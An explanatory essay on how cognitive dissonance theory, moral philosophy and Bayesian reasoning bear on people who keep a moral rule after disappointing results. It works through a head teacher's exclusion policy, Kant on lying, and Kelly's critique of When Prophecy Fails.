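# Cognitive dissonance and moral rules: why people may hold harder to a moral code when its results disappoint

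## What is cognitive dissonance, and what does it predict when a moral code fails?

According to a theory the American social psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957, cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when they hold thoughts that do not fit together. Festinger compared dissonance to hunger because it drives people to make their thoughts fit, as hunger drives them to eat. Any change of belief, behaviour or emphasis that lessens the discomfort counts as dissonance reduction. The theory became one of the most influential in psychology, and people often use it to explain why believers cling to a belief after events contradict it.

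Moral codes are an obvious place to apply cognitive dissonance theory. Some people live by a rule-based ethic, which judges acts by whether they follow rules rather than by their results in each case. Others favour cost–benefit reasoning, which means choosing the act whose foreseeable results look best even if it breaks a rule. People with firm rules often also expect that following them will bring good results. A pacifist may expect non-resistance to disarm an aggressor. A religious community may expect strict observance to keep families together, a libertarian may expect people to prosper if the state leaves them alone, and a socialist may expect the same of common ownership. When the good result does not arrive, the believer has a moral rule, a forecast and a fact that no longer fit together.

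Suppose a head teacher believes that justice requires excluding from school every pupil who fights. She also expects fights to fall once pupils see that she means it. After two years of applying the rule, there are still 40 fights a year, about as many as when she started.

### The claim and the ratio

Festinger used the word "cognition" for anything a person knows or believes about the world, herself or her own behaviour. Two cognitions may be irrelevant to each other. If they are relevant, they are consonant when one follows from the other, and dissonant when, taking the two alone, the opposite of one follows from the other. Here "follows" covers a person's expectations as well as logical implication. One of Festinger's examples is a man who is afraid even though he knows that only friends are nearby. Because people's expectations differ, the same two cognitions can be dissonant for one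 person and not for another.

The fact that there are still 40 fights a year contradicts the head teacher's forecast that exclusion would reduce fighting, but not her belief that justice requires exclusion. It is also hard to reconcile with her knowledge that she continues to exclude pupils. A head who had never expected exclusion to reduce fighting would have much less reason to feel uncomfortable.

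How strong the dissonance is depends on how much the thoughts matter to the person and on how large a share of them clash. The usual way to combine the two is a ratio:

dissonance = importance of the clashing thoughts ÷ importance of all relevant thoughts, clashing and supporting

Put her policy at the centre and give each related thought a weight. The 40 fights clash with the policy and weigh 4. Her knowledge that some excluded pupils have fallen badly behind also clashes, and weighs 2. In support she has her sense that it is fair to treat every fighter alike (2) and the backing of parents (2). That makes 6 against and 4 for:

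6 ÷ (6 + 4) = 0.6

Now suppose the number of fights stays the same. If she finds 5 more units of support and gives the bad news the same weight, the ratio falls to 6 ÷ (6 + 9) = 0.4. If she instead finds no new support but comes to think that the bad news matters less, so that the clash shrinks from 6 to 2, the ratio falls to 2 ÷ (2 + 4) = 0.33.

*A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* (Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm, 2020) instead describes the ratio as the proportion of dissonant to consonant thoughts, which would give 1.5, 0.67 and 0.5 for the same three situations. Both versions rank the situations in the same order.

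The weights are made up, and the real ones would be hard to find. Festinger conceded that listing all of a person's relevant thoughts was hopeless. He also held that dissonance grows with the importance of what is at stake, which the ratio doesn't capture, since doubling every weight leaves it at 0.6. A dispute over school ties with the same ratio should trouble the head far less. The arithmetic is useful only for seeing which moves would ease the discomfort.

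Later versions of the theory set narrower conditions for dissonance. Buttlar, Pauer and van Harreveld (2025), in *The model of ambivalent choice and dissonant commitment*, note that by 1964 Festinger tied it especially to the period after a decision, when a person has committed herself to a course of action. Commitment is stronger when the decision was voluntary, important, explicit, repeated or hard to revoke. They cite an experiment by Jack Brehm in which people who pledged to eat a disliked vegetable repeatedly over the coming weeks experienced more dissonance than people who had to eat it only that day. Other researchers added that the person must feel responsible for a foreseeable bad consequence (a condition that later experiments called into doubt), or that the clash must threaten her picture of herself as competent or moral. The head teacher meets more or less all of these conditions,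 so if the theory applies to anyone, it should apply to her. She chose the rule, announced it, renews it with each exclusion and thinks of herself as just.

### The ways out

Festinger named three broad ways to reduce dissonance: changing one of the conflicting thoughts, adding thoughts that fit, or making the conflict less important. The head teacher has at least seven options, which include specific forms of these three and a few that later researchers added.

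She can drop the rule. Festinger thought that reversing a decision works as a remedy only when more than half of the relevant thoughts count against it, and at 0.6 she is past that point. If she drops the rule, the 4 thoughts that supported it clash with what she is now doing and the 6 that clashed support her, so the ratio falls to 0.4. But dropping the rule also brings a new thought, that she put dozens of children out of school for nothing. If that thought has a weight of 3, the ratio is 7 ÷ 13, or 0.54, which is hardly better than the 0.6 she began with. It would be easier to drop only the forecast that fights would fall, and hold that justice demands exclusion whether or not they do.

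She could also change the practice, no longer applying the rule to every scuffle while still believing in it. Festinger pointed out that many smokers simply stop when they learn that smoking is harmful. But if she thinks exceptions are unjust, making them replaces one clash with another. She might do better to change the school, by putting more staff in the corridors at lunchtime to reduce fights. Festinger thought people rarely have enough control over their surroundings to do this, but a head teacher has more than most.

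Adding supporting thoughts is easier. The head may think that the corridors feel calmer, that the fights are perhaps less vicious, and that new parents mention the policy when they apply for places. All of this may be true, but Festinger predicted that people search selectively for support, like a smoker who avidly reads criticism of the research on smoking and avoids articles that praise it. The head visits strict schools where fighting fell but not those where it didn't. The thoughts she gathers supply the 5 extra units of support, and they also make the policy more uncomfortable to abandon. With 9 units of support instead of 4, abandoning it would leave her dissonance at 9 ÷ 15, or 0.6, before any regret about the excluded pupils.

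She can also play down the result, which psychologists call trivialising. She might tell herself that forty fights a year is about one a week in term time, and that every school has that many. Or she can accept that the figure is bad but deny responsibility for it, by saying that the quarrels start online at the weekend and that the governors left her no alternative to a strict policy.

Someone can dismiss the figure itself by discrediting its source, for example by suggesting that the deputy who keeps the log writes down every shove or has never believed in discipline. Festinger expected people to misread unwelcome information they could not avoid, or to deny its validity, and to reject those who disagreed with them.

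The last option is to seek allies. A head who joins other heads who have the same policy and the same disappointing figures will easily find agreement, and Festinger thought that beliefs could survive very strong contrary evidence under those conditions. He also thought such people would start looking for converts. His best-known case is a flying-saucer group of 1954, though Kelly (2025) disputes the standard account of it.

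A person can respond in any of these ways in good faith. The log may really be unreliable, and the quarrels may really start online. Dissonance theory is about why a person looks for such an explanation, and the explanation can be true whatever the motive.

Most research on how people reduce dissonance has concentrated on those who change an attitude to fit something they have done, according to Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues in *Cognitive Dissonance*. A typical participant writes an essay against her own opinion and then reports her opinion again. Her situation is quite different from that of a head teacher whose forecast has failed. The evidence from the essay experiments is also in question, because a replication in 39 laboratories did not find the effect of free choice that the theory predicts.

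### Persistence, defence and intensification

People loosely say a believer "doubled down" when any of three different things has happened. Suppose the head rated her confidence in the rule at 8 out of 10 before the two-year figures came in.

In persistence, she sees the figures and still says 8, and her other beliefs don't change. In defence, she changes other beliefs to protect the rule, and now thinks that staff have applied it inconsistently or that the log is wrong. In intensification, which is the only one of the three that is doubling down in the strict sense, she holds the rule more strongly than before, at 9 or 10.

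Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. She may persist without any dissonance, because she paid the figures little attention, judged two years too short a trial, or never rested the rule on its results. Defence shows that something is protecting the belief, but not that the belief has grown stronger. She may blame the log while her confidence still falls from 8 to 6. Louder campaigning doesn't prove firmer conviction either. According to Festinger, people look for converts because they need the support, so a head who begins lecturing at conferences may have more doubts than she did a year ago.

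To show that someone's belief intensified, a researcher has to know how strong it was at the start. A rating of 9 after the figures means little without the earlier rating of 8. Comparing groups afterwards is a weaker substitute. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) point out that laboratory researchers have often inferred a change of attitude from a difference between groups, which can arise because the comparison group's attitude changed. If heads who saw bad figures ended up more confident than heads who saw none, the second group might have lost confidence for some other reason.

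If the head does not become more certain, that does not refute Festinger's theory either, because she can get from 0.6 to 0.33 by playing down the fights while her confidence in the rule stays the same. Festinger did describe one way that dissonance can make people more certain. When a reward for acting against an opinion is almost enough to persuade someone but she refuses it, she has to live with what she gave up, and she can ease that by becoming surer that she was right. If the local authority had offered the school money to relax the policy, and the head had turned it down after some hesitation, the theory would give a reason to expect a 9.

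### Which way out will she take?

So far the theory predicts that the head will be uncomfortable and will try to reduce the clash, and that she will try harder the bigger it is. It does not yet predict whether she will drop the rule or keep it and blame the deputy. Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues note that Festinger never spelled out when people would prefer one remedy to another, beyond saying that it depended on many things, such as the situation, the personality and the thoughts involved.

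Festinger's general answer is that the thought least resistant to change gives way. A thought resists change when it reflects a plain fact, when many other thoughts fit with it, and when changing it would be painful or involve a loss. The maximum dissonance between two thoughts equals the resistance of the less resistant one, because any more would make that thought change and end the dissonance.

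Dissonance theory predicts that the head teacher will change her reading of the figures before she doubts the count or gives up the rule. The count of 40 is in her own school's log, and she broke up some of those fights herself, so she will find it hard to believe that they did not happen. The rule is tied to her idea of justice, her reputation and two years of decisions about children. Her view of what the count means is much easier to change, because nobody knows how many fights there would have been without the policy. When the facts are that unclear, changing one's mind about them is mostly a matter of finding someone who agrees. In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto argue that this is generally true of moral matters, where gut reactions are difficult to change and beliefs about costs and benefits shift to fit them.

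If she retires, her successor inherits the policy, the log and the 40 fights, but he never announced the rule and has excluded nobody. For him the rule may well be the thought that is easiest to change, and the same principle predicts that he will drop it within a term. Dissonance theory does not predict that people always hold on to a failing rule. Festinger even suggested that someone close to the limit might look for more bad news, so that the dissonance would become strong enough to make them give up the belief.

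The principle that the least resistant belief changes can predict an outcome only if someone measures resistance beforehand, for instance by asking the head, before the figures arrive, how hard it would be for her to give up each belief. If a researcher waits to see which belief changed and then calls it the least resistant, the principle will fit any outcome.

Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues review many other accounts of how people choose a way to reduce dissonance. On one account, people forget a clash over something trivial, change their attitude over something moderately important, and reaffirm their original view over something very important. On another, people use only one remedy at a time and take the first one available, so the head's response might depend on whether a governor happened to ask her about the log or the lunchtime rota. On a third, the audience matters, since people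 may justify themselves in front of friends and family when backing down would be embarrassing. Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues themselves treat dissonance reduction as a way of managing emotion, drawing on findings that people tend to turn away from very upsetting material but reinterpret material they expect to meet again. The figures on fighting upset the head and come back every year, so it isn't clear which she would do. The review concludes that the field had no general model of dissonance reduction.

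The head teacher may also fail to reduce her dissonance. Festinger said that the pressure to reduce dissonance does not guarantee success, and he thought that people differ a good deal in how much dissonance they can tolerate. If she cannot dispute the log or question the rule, and no colleague will tell her that the figures are better than they look, the theory predicts that she will keep excluding pupils and reading the log, and will stay uncomfortable.

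## When does a bad result count against a moral rule?

The head teacher may be right to keep her rule even if she is uncomfortable. Whether the 40 fights should change her mind depends on which of her beliefs they are evidence against.

She holds at least three beliefs: that exclusion is right in itself, that it will bring good results, and that people can follow the rule. People can follow it only if teachers report every fight, even between pupils they like, and she has the nerve to exclude a governor's son. Most moral codes involve the same three kinds of belief. A pacifist may think that killing is wrong, expect non-resistance to disarm aggressors, and assume that people under attack can refrain from fighting back.

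The log is direct evidence only about her forecast. Finding that teachers had let some fighters off would be direct evidence only about whether people can follow the rule. Even if fights had fallen to zero, that would not have shown that exclusion is just, since a colleague who thinks it unjust to exclude a child over one scuffle could accept that exclusion had ended the fighting and still object to it.

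Results can count against her belief that exclusion is right if she holds it because she expects exclusion to work. One way to find out is to ask her, before the figures come in, whether exclusion would still be right if it made no difference to the number of fights. If she says no, the 40 fights count against the whole code; otherwise they count only against her forecast. Her answer is much less reliable once she has seen the figures, because it is then more comfortable for her to say yes.

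### What different moral theories make of bad results

Deontologists hold that some acts are duties, and others forbidden, even when breaking the rule would do more good. Immanuel Kant defended an extreme version of this view in his 1797 essay *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*. In his example, a would-be murderer asks a householder whether the householder's friend is hiding inside. Timmermann explains in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (2025) that the householder can't stay silent because the murderer is threatening to kill him too. Kant held that the householder must tell the truth.

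Kant distinguished doing harm from doing wrong. If the truthful answer leads the murderer to the friend, the friend suffers harm, but Kant considered this an accident, since the householder was not free to say anything else. A lie would wrong people in general, because it undermines the trust on which contracts depend. Suppose the friend has slipped out unnoticed, and the householder lies and says that he isn't there. The murderer turns back, meets the friend in the street and kills him. Kant held the householder responsible for that death, but would not have done so if the friend had died after a truthful answer.

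So nothing that happens to the friend could count against the duty to be truthful. Kant mentioned that neighbours might catch the murderer while he searched the house, and Timmermann agrees that in real life a lie might not save anyone, but Kant's conclusion doesn't depend on these predictions. A person who calls truthfulness an unconditional duty, but brings up the neighbours whenever anyone mentions the dead friend, is also relying on a belief about results, and results can count against that belief.

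Few philosophers like this conclusion. Korsgaard, in *The Right to Lie*, describes the worry that Kant's theory leaves people powerless against evil. Timmermann calls the argument about contracts "woefully inadequate philosophically" and traces it to a 1750 pamphlet by the theologian Johann David Michaelis. Still, Kant's essay shows clearly how a moral rule can be made immune to results. If the head teacher held her rule as Kant held truthfulness, she could agree that exclusion had not reduced fighting and still exclude pupils, but she would have to stop telling parents that it works.

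Under threshold deontology, a common compromise, a rule holds until the consequences of keeping it become bad enough, and then the consequences decide. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, a person may not torture someone innocent to save two others but may do so to save a thousand. The threshold may be the same for every rule or may rise with the seriousness of the wrong, so that stepping on a snail is much easier to justify than stepping on a baby.

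For a threshold deontologist, 40 fights a year, most of them scuffles, would hardly release the head from a duty of justice, but the deaths of several excluded pupils might. It is hard to justify setting the threshold at any particular number, such as a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. According to the encyclopedia entry, a threshold also has an odd consequence. If the number of people in danger is one short of it, someone could apparently make it permissible to kill an innocent person to save the group by first putting one more bystander in danger. In practice, a head who has never said what would be bad enough can also conclude every year that the latest figures fall short of the threshold.

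Consequentialists think acts are right or wrong because of their results. Rule consequentialists judge rules by their results and then judge acts by those rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* describes a version in which an act is wrong if the best code prohibits it. The best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation, perhaps 90 per cent, accepted it.

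On this view, evidence that exclusion does no good is also evidence that it isn't right. But two years in one school is weak evidence, because a rule's rightness depends on how it could be expected to do if nearly everyone accepted it, and a rule with good expected results can still turn out badly in a particular place. A pacifist can likewise argue that non-resistance would work if nearly everyone accepted it, and that an invasion by people who reject it is no test. That may be true, but then hardly any actual event could test the pacifist's rule.

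Rule consequentialists also care whether people can follow a rule, because a demanding code is harder to teach. The encyclopedia entry compares a simple code worth *n* with a demanding one worth *n* + 5. If the burden of getting people to accept them reduces these values by 1 and 7 respectively, the simple code is better, at *n* − 1 compared with *n* − 2. If the head's staff keep making exceptions, a rule consequentialist has a reason to look for a rule the staff can keep. Someone with Kant's view of duty could attribute the exceptions to the staff's weakness and leave the rule unchanged.

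### Rule worship

Rules have least authority for people who treat them as rules of thumb, shortcuts that usually lead to the best result. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart defended this view in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956). He imagined a rule that gives the best possible result in 99 per cent of cases, which anyone short of time should follow. But if a person has worked out the consequences in her case, is certain that her calculation is impartial, and knows that breaking the rule would prevent avoidable misery, Smart argued that keeping it is "superstitious rule-worship". He compared it to sailors steering by an almanac that is right 99 per cent of the time, even after they have calculated their position directly and found the almanac wrong.

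Smart first accused rule consequentialists of rule worship. In *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973) he extended the charge to deontologists whose rules lead to avoidable misery that no principle of justice or fairness explains. The charge has less force against them because it assumes that rules exist to produce good results. A Kantian who tells the truth to a murderer does so because he believes truthfulness is a duty whatever the results.

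Rule consequentialists reply that the best code would include a rule requiring people to prevent disaster, even if they have to break other rules to do it. This rule doesn't permit lying for a slightly better result, since it applies only when a great deal is at stake. It is hard to say how much must be at stake, and Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, asks whether the rule is too vague. Rule consequentialists also point out that it is difficult to trust people who will break a promise whenever they calculate that doing so would have better results, and that losing this trust is itself a bad result. The dispute continues, and Brad Hooker (2026), in *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale*, discusses rule worship among the objections to the theory.

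Smart himself gave a better reply by conceding that people calculate badly when they are in a hurry or when their own interests are involved. A man deciding whether to divorce will probably exaggerate his unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children, so he may do better to trust ordinary morality than his own estimate. Smart also agreed that a navigator who is likely enough to make mistakes should stick to the almanac.

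This applies even to people with very good judgment. Suppose that Smart's rule gives the best result in 99 per cent of cases, and that the head teacher judges 95 per cent of individual cases correctly. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 are genuine exceptions, and she spots 95 of them. In the other 9,900 she should follow the rule, but she wrongly sees an exception in 495. So when she decides to break the rule, she is right 95 times out of 590, or about 16 per cent of the time. If mistakes in either direction are equally bad, she should trust her own calculation over the rule only when she errs in fewer than 1 per cent of cases.

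The sailors are foolish only because Smart stipulated that they are sure of their calculations. The psychologists Will Bennis, Douglas Medin and Daniel Bartels similarly argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Calculation and Moral Rules* (2010) that calculation reliably finds the best option only in the narrow range of situations where people can clearly anticipate the consequences, and that following moral rules may lead to better results elsewhere. Hooker, too, argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists should recommend deciding mostly by rules. A person can therefore have good reason to keep following a moral rule after a bad result, even if she cares only about results.

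This argument defends a rule against bad results in single cases. If a rule is right 99 per cent of the time, she should expect an exclusion to go badly now and then. But two years of figures for the whole school are evidence of whether the rule is right that often. In some experiments, people adjust how far they rely on moral rules after seeing how their decisions turn out, as anyone who uses rules of thumb should.

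### Blaming something other than the rule

Even if a direct test shows that the forecast was wrong, it may not refute the rule. To get from "exclusion reduces fighting" to "there will be fewer fights in the log", the head needs several auxiliary assumptions, such as that staff applied the rule properly, that the deputy counted fights the same way each year, and that the new pupils were no rougher than the old ones. If the forecast fails, a mistake in any of these assumptions could be the reason.

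The French writer Benjamin Constant, whose attack on Kant prompted the essay on lying, had noticed this in politics. His example was the principle that nobody is bound by laws he had no part in making. A small community can apply it directly, but a large country would fall apart unless it added a "middle principle" that citizens may take part through representatives. Constant thought the collapse would be evidence of the lawgiver's ignorance or incompetence, not evidence against the principle. Kant praised the remark but insisted that middle principles may only specify how a principle applies, never make exceptions to it.

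The same idea became important in the philosophy of science. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, traces it to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who observed that an experiment tests a whole group of hypotheses together. If the prediction fails, at least one hypothesis is wrong, but the experiment does not show which. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended this to all beliefs. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher of science, described scientists as keeping a "hard core" of central claims and adjusting a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions around it. He thought science progresses when such adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true.

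Gershman gives two examples involving the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Le Verrier and the English astronomer John Couch Adams kept the theory and dropped the assumption that astronomers had found all the planets. They showed that the pull of an unseen planet would explain the irregularities, and a year later observers found Neptune. Le Verrier then proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, and Le Verrier died believing in it, but it does not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit without it. Le Verrier blamed an auxiliary assumption both times and was right only once, so we can't tell whether someone is right to blame an auxiliary assumption just from seeing her do it.

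### How far should her confidence fall?

Gershman works out how much to blame each belief using Bayes' rule, from probability theory. The rule multiplies the probability each possibility had before the evidence by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose that before the figures arrive, the head thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the rule cuts fights and a 0.6 probability that staff applied it properly. She treats the two as independent. If both are true, she thinks the chance that fights will not fall is 0.1, and otherwise 0.8. When the figures arrive, she learns that fights have not fallen.

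| Possibility | Before | Chance of no fall | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule works, staff applied it properly | 0.54 | 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.13 |
| Rule works, staff did not apply it properly | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.288 | 0.68 |
| Rule does not work, staff applied it properly | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.048 | 0.11 |
| Rule does not work, staff did not apply it properly | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.032 | 0.08 |
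| Total | 1 | | 0.422 | 1 |

The top two rows add up to 0.81, so her belief that the rule works drops only from 0.9 to 0.81. Her belief that staff applied it properly drops from 0.6 to 0.24. She now thinks the staff probably misapplied the rule, and she is still fairly sure that it works. She blames the staff more because she trusted them less than the rule to begin with. Her conclusion follows from the laws of probability, even though it looks like an excuse to an outsider.

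Her successor shares her doubts about the staff but starts with a 0.5 probability that the rule works, and ends at 0.32. She still thinks the rule probably works and he thinks it probably doesn't, though they have read the same log and reasoned equally well. A critic of the head would have to ask where her initial 0.9 came from. If she based it on visits only to strict schools where fighting had fallen, her updated estimate will still reflect that mistake, even if her arithmetic is correct.

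If inspectors had watched the school for the whole two years and confirmed that staff applied the rule properly, the same figures would have lowered the head's confidence in the rule from 0.9 to 0.53. Without the inspections, her confidence fell less, mainly because she didn't know what the staff had done.

Gershman stresses that a strong belief can survive bad news in this way without any motivated reasoning (reasoning bent towards a conclusion the person wants). He doesn't deny that motivated reasoning exists, and he considers it an open question whether people are rational in the way his model describes. He reports an experiment, run with Dorfman and others, which suggests that they partly are. Participants played prospectors choosing between two mines. In one version, a tycoon sometimes secretly replaced a mine's contents with gold, and in another a bandit sometimes replaced them with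 rocks. Participants learned less from finding rocks when a bandit might have put them there, as the model predicts. But they also gave good news more weight than bad overall, which the bandit doesn't explain.

### Can bad news make her more confident?

In this model, the head's belief that the rule works can stay almost where it was, but it cannot rise. If the rule works, the chance that fights fail to fall is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.38. If it doesn't work, the chance is 0.8. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the rule works by the ratio of these chances, 0.38 ÷ 0.8, so the odds go from 9 to 1 down to about 4.3 to 1. The less she trusts her staff, the closer the ratio gets to 1. It reaches 1 only if she was certain all along that they had misapplied the rule, in which case the figures are no evidence about whether the rule works.

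Persistence can therefore be reasonable if the test was poor enough. Defence can be reasonable too, if she blames the staff but also loses a little confidence in the rule. Intensification is much harder to justify. Under certain conditions, she has made a mistake if the bad figures themselves raise her confidence in the rule from 0.9 to 0.95.

The main condition for the figures to count against the rule is that, given all her other assumptions, the head expected such figures to be more likely if the rule fails than if it works. She must also have learned nothing else at the same time. If she hears in the same week that fights have doubled at every similar school in the city, 40 fights may be evidence in favour of exclusion. The claim must stay the same too. If she was 90 per cent sure that exclusion would reduce fighting, and is now 95 per cent sure that it stops fighting from getting worse,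 she is judging a different claim. The calculation also leaves out her belief that justice requires exclusion, which she might become surer of for reasons unrelated to the log.

Suspicion of the source can sometimes break the main condition. Gershman describes work by Jern and colleagues on readers who suspect researchers of distorting their findings. When a study contradicts these readers, they can rationally become both more suspicious and more confident in their original belief. But this requires a particular kind of suspicion. Suppose the head thinks her deputy might hide a fall in fights because he dislikes the policy. If he would hide any fall, whatever its cause, a bad report is weaker evidence against the rule, and worthless if he is certain to hide it, but it is never evidence for the rule. A bad report can make her more confident only if she thinks he is more likely to hide a fall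 if the rule works than if it doesn't. With the numbers above, and supposing he would report honestly if the rule failed, she would have to expect him to hide a fall more than two times in three if it worked. She would also be assuming that he knows whether the rule works, which she doesn't know herself.

### What repeated excuses cost

Suppose the figures are just as bad for two more years. The head could again explain them by saying that staff have never applied the rule properly. If the staff behaved the same way in both periods, her belief in the rule falls only from 0.81 to 0.79, and it will never fall below 0.78, however many bad years follow.

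This excuse protects one part of her moral code by damaging another. She now puts the probability that staff applied the rule properly at about 0.15. She therefore has to accept that for four years she has probably been putting children out of school under a botched version of her own policy, and that those years can't show that the proper version works. She has also lost much of her reason to think that people can follow the rule.

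She might instead find a new explanation each time, such as careless staff in the first two years, building works in the next two and then a difficult intake. Suppose each period had a 0.4 chance, independent of the others, that something would spoil the test. Her belief in the rule then falls from 0.9 to 0.81, 0.67, 0.49 and 0.31 over four disappointing periods. Each excuse is about as plausible as the last, but the chance that something would spoil all four tests was less than 3 per cent.

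Or, if the head thinks the staff were careless, she can retrain them and have someone check until she is 90 per cent sure that they are applying the rule properly. Another set of bad figures would then lower her confidence in the rule from 0.81 to 0.48, while a fall in fights would raise it to 0.95. She can also check the log by comparing the deputy's entries with the corridor cameras. A similar check settled a dispute in the 1920s between the physicists Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson over whether certain experiments produced charged particles, which their assistants detected by watching for flashes on a screen. As Gershman recounts, Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick showed that Pettersson's assistants reported just as many flashes when no particles could have been there.

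Gershman's model treats what people call an ad hoc explanation as an ordinary hypothesis that fits the evidence very well but was improbable beforehand. So it helps if the head writes down what could go wrong, and how likely she thinks it is, before the figures come in. A worry about staff training deserves more weight if she noted it in the first term than if it first occurs to her on the day she reads the log.

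Believers can also protect a moral rule by adding exceptions, so that "exclude every pupil who fights" becomes "exclude every pupil who fights, unless he was provoked". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology, many philosophers find such exceptions ad hoc, while others think that short moral rules were always abbreviations of longer ones. Either way, the head can't count the old figures as a test of the amended rule, so she needs to make a new forecast for it. If she instead says that the benefits lie in her pupils' characters, where no log could show them, then neither 40 fights nor a fall to ten would be evidence for or against the rule.

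## Do believers become more committed when events prove them wrong?

A bad result should rarely make a reasonable person surer of the belief it contradicts. The claim that believers nonetheless grow more fervent when events prove them wrong rests mainly on a 1956 book by Festinger and two fellow psychologists, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. *When Prophecy Fails* describes a small group near Chicago who expected flying saucers to rescue them from a flood. Festinger set out his theory of cognitive dissonance in full a year later. Some scholars have since used the book to explain how Christianity spread after the crucifixion.

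### Waiting for the flood

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, believed that beings from other planets guided her hand as she wrote down their messages. In 1954 she announced that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and that flying saucers would collect believers the day before. Her main followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian, both former Christian missionaries. The university dismissed him that December for promoting Martin's teachings too aggressively.

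Festinger, Riecken and Schachter read about Martin in a newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, all of them pretending to believe. They had a prediction to test. They thought that a believer whom events contradict will become more fervent, and try harder to convert others, if five conditions hold:

1. She is deeply convinced, and the belief affects what she does.
2. She has done something important for the belief that is hard to undo.
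3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute it beyond doubt.
4. Such events happen, and she recognises them.
5. She has the support of other believers.

The first two conditions make the belief hard to give up, while the next two give people strong reason to drop it. The authors thought the fifth determines whether the belief survives, because few people can keep believing alone.

On 20 December the followers gathered at Martin's house. They had practised a password ("I left my hat at home"), prepared stamped envelopes as passports and removed all the metal from their clothes. Martin sent them hurrying outside several times to meet a saucer, but none came. Early the next morning she wrote down a new message, and she now believed that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

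Festinger and his colleagues reported that this "Christmas message" changed the group's behavior. Members who had turned away most reporters now telephoned the newspapers and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve, hoping for a late arrival. According to the book, the people who had given up the most for the belief held to it most firmly, and Martin and the Laugheads still believed.

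### What the observers wrote down

Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared this story with UFO magazines of the 1950s and with Festinger's own papers, including a recently unsealed box. He concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew they were false.

*When Prophecy Fails* needed to show that the group recruited little before the prophecy failed and much more afterwards. It described a brief burst of publicity in August and September 1954, followed by secrecy. Kelly found that Martin had been writing down instructions to spread the news since April. Festinger and his colleagues also thought that none of the more than fifty editors and publishers who received Charles Laughead's August letter had printed it, but the UFO magazine *Roundhouse* published it in September and a second letter in October. The first letter promised a book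 of Martin's teachings. Martin also fell out with the local police over her efforts to convert high-school students. The observers noted that she said her job until the cataclysm was to gather in recruits, or "initiates", which is closer to the word she used.

Some of Kelly's other evidence is easier to dispute. On 18 December Riecken wrote that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing", and that Laughead was delighted with it. By then the saucers had already missed one promised pick-up, so the authors could have called this a response to an early disappointment. Kelly answers that they changed the starting date to suit their argument. In early December Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, which the authors treated as part of a quiet period. When she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half on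 18 December, they treated it as vigorous recruiting. The evidence from the April messages doesn't depend on which disappointment one counts from.

Kelly also found little sign of lasting belief after the failure. An observer who arrived on Christmas Day saw no recruiting and no leadership. In 1955 Martin told the editor of *The Saucerian* that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. She later taught for decades as Sister Thedra, and her followers filled 24 books with her teachings, but Kelly found no defense of the flood prediction or the Christmas message in any of them.

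Festinger's accounts differ on how firmly the members had believed in the first place. In the 1956 book, only 8 of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, where the Laugheads lived, were heavily committed, and 18 hardly counted as members. A year later, he described a group of 25 to 30 people who believed completely.

The observers also interfered far more than they admitted. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him shortly before the predicted flood that he was God's favourite son. When no saucer came, Riecken pressed members to admit that the prophecy had failed and mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure. He then went outside, told Laughead that he was struggling with his own faith, and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had given up just about everything and could not let himself doubt. Riecken thought this confirmed Festinger's theory. He went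 back in and declared that his doubts were gone. Festinger described Martin as brightening "fantastically", and she then wrote the Christmas message.

Another observer, Liz Williams, told the group a made-up dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood, and Martin took it as independent confirmation of the prophecy. Williams later faked automatic writing for another member. When a psychologist came to check on the Laugheads' children, Williams revealed that she was a researcher and told the psychologist to stop investigating. *Alarm Bells Went Off*, an article in The Debrief about Kelly's work, reports that the authors and their observers made up a third of the group. Festinger's own team therefore supplied much of the social support that he had listed as his fifth condition.

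### What is left of the case

Kelly's critics accept much of this. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO and conspiracy beliefs, told The Debrief that he had always had serious concerns about the infiltration. But he thought Kelly focused too narrowly on recruiting and should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. He also doubted that the flaws in one study damage the idea of cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly supposes.

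Gulyas and Kelly disagree in part about which belief the night of 20 December tested. Kelly counts only the flood prophecy and the Christmas message. He notes that Festinger and his colleagues judged the Millerites, American Christians who expected Christ to return in 1844, by whether they gave up that expectation, and never suggested that they should have given up Christianity. By the same standard, a person who still believed in flying saucers in 1956 had not held on to a refuted belief. This seems fair, but it means Kelly's findings don't show whether the wider belief grew stronger.

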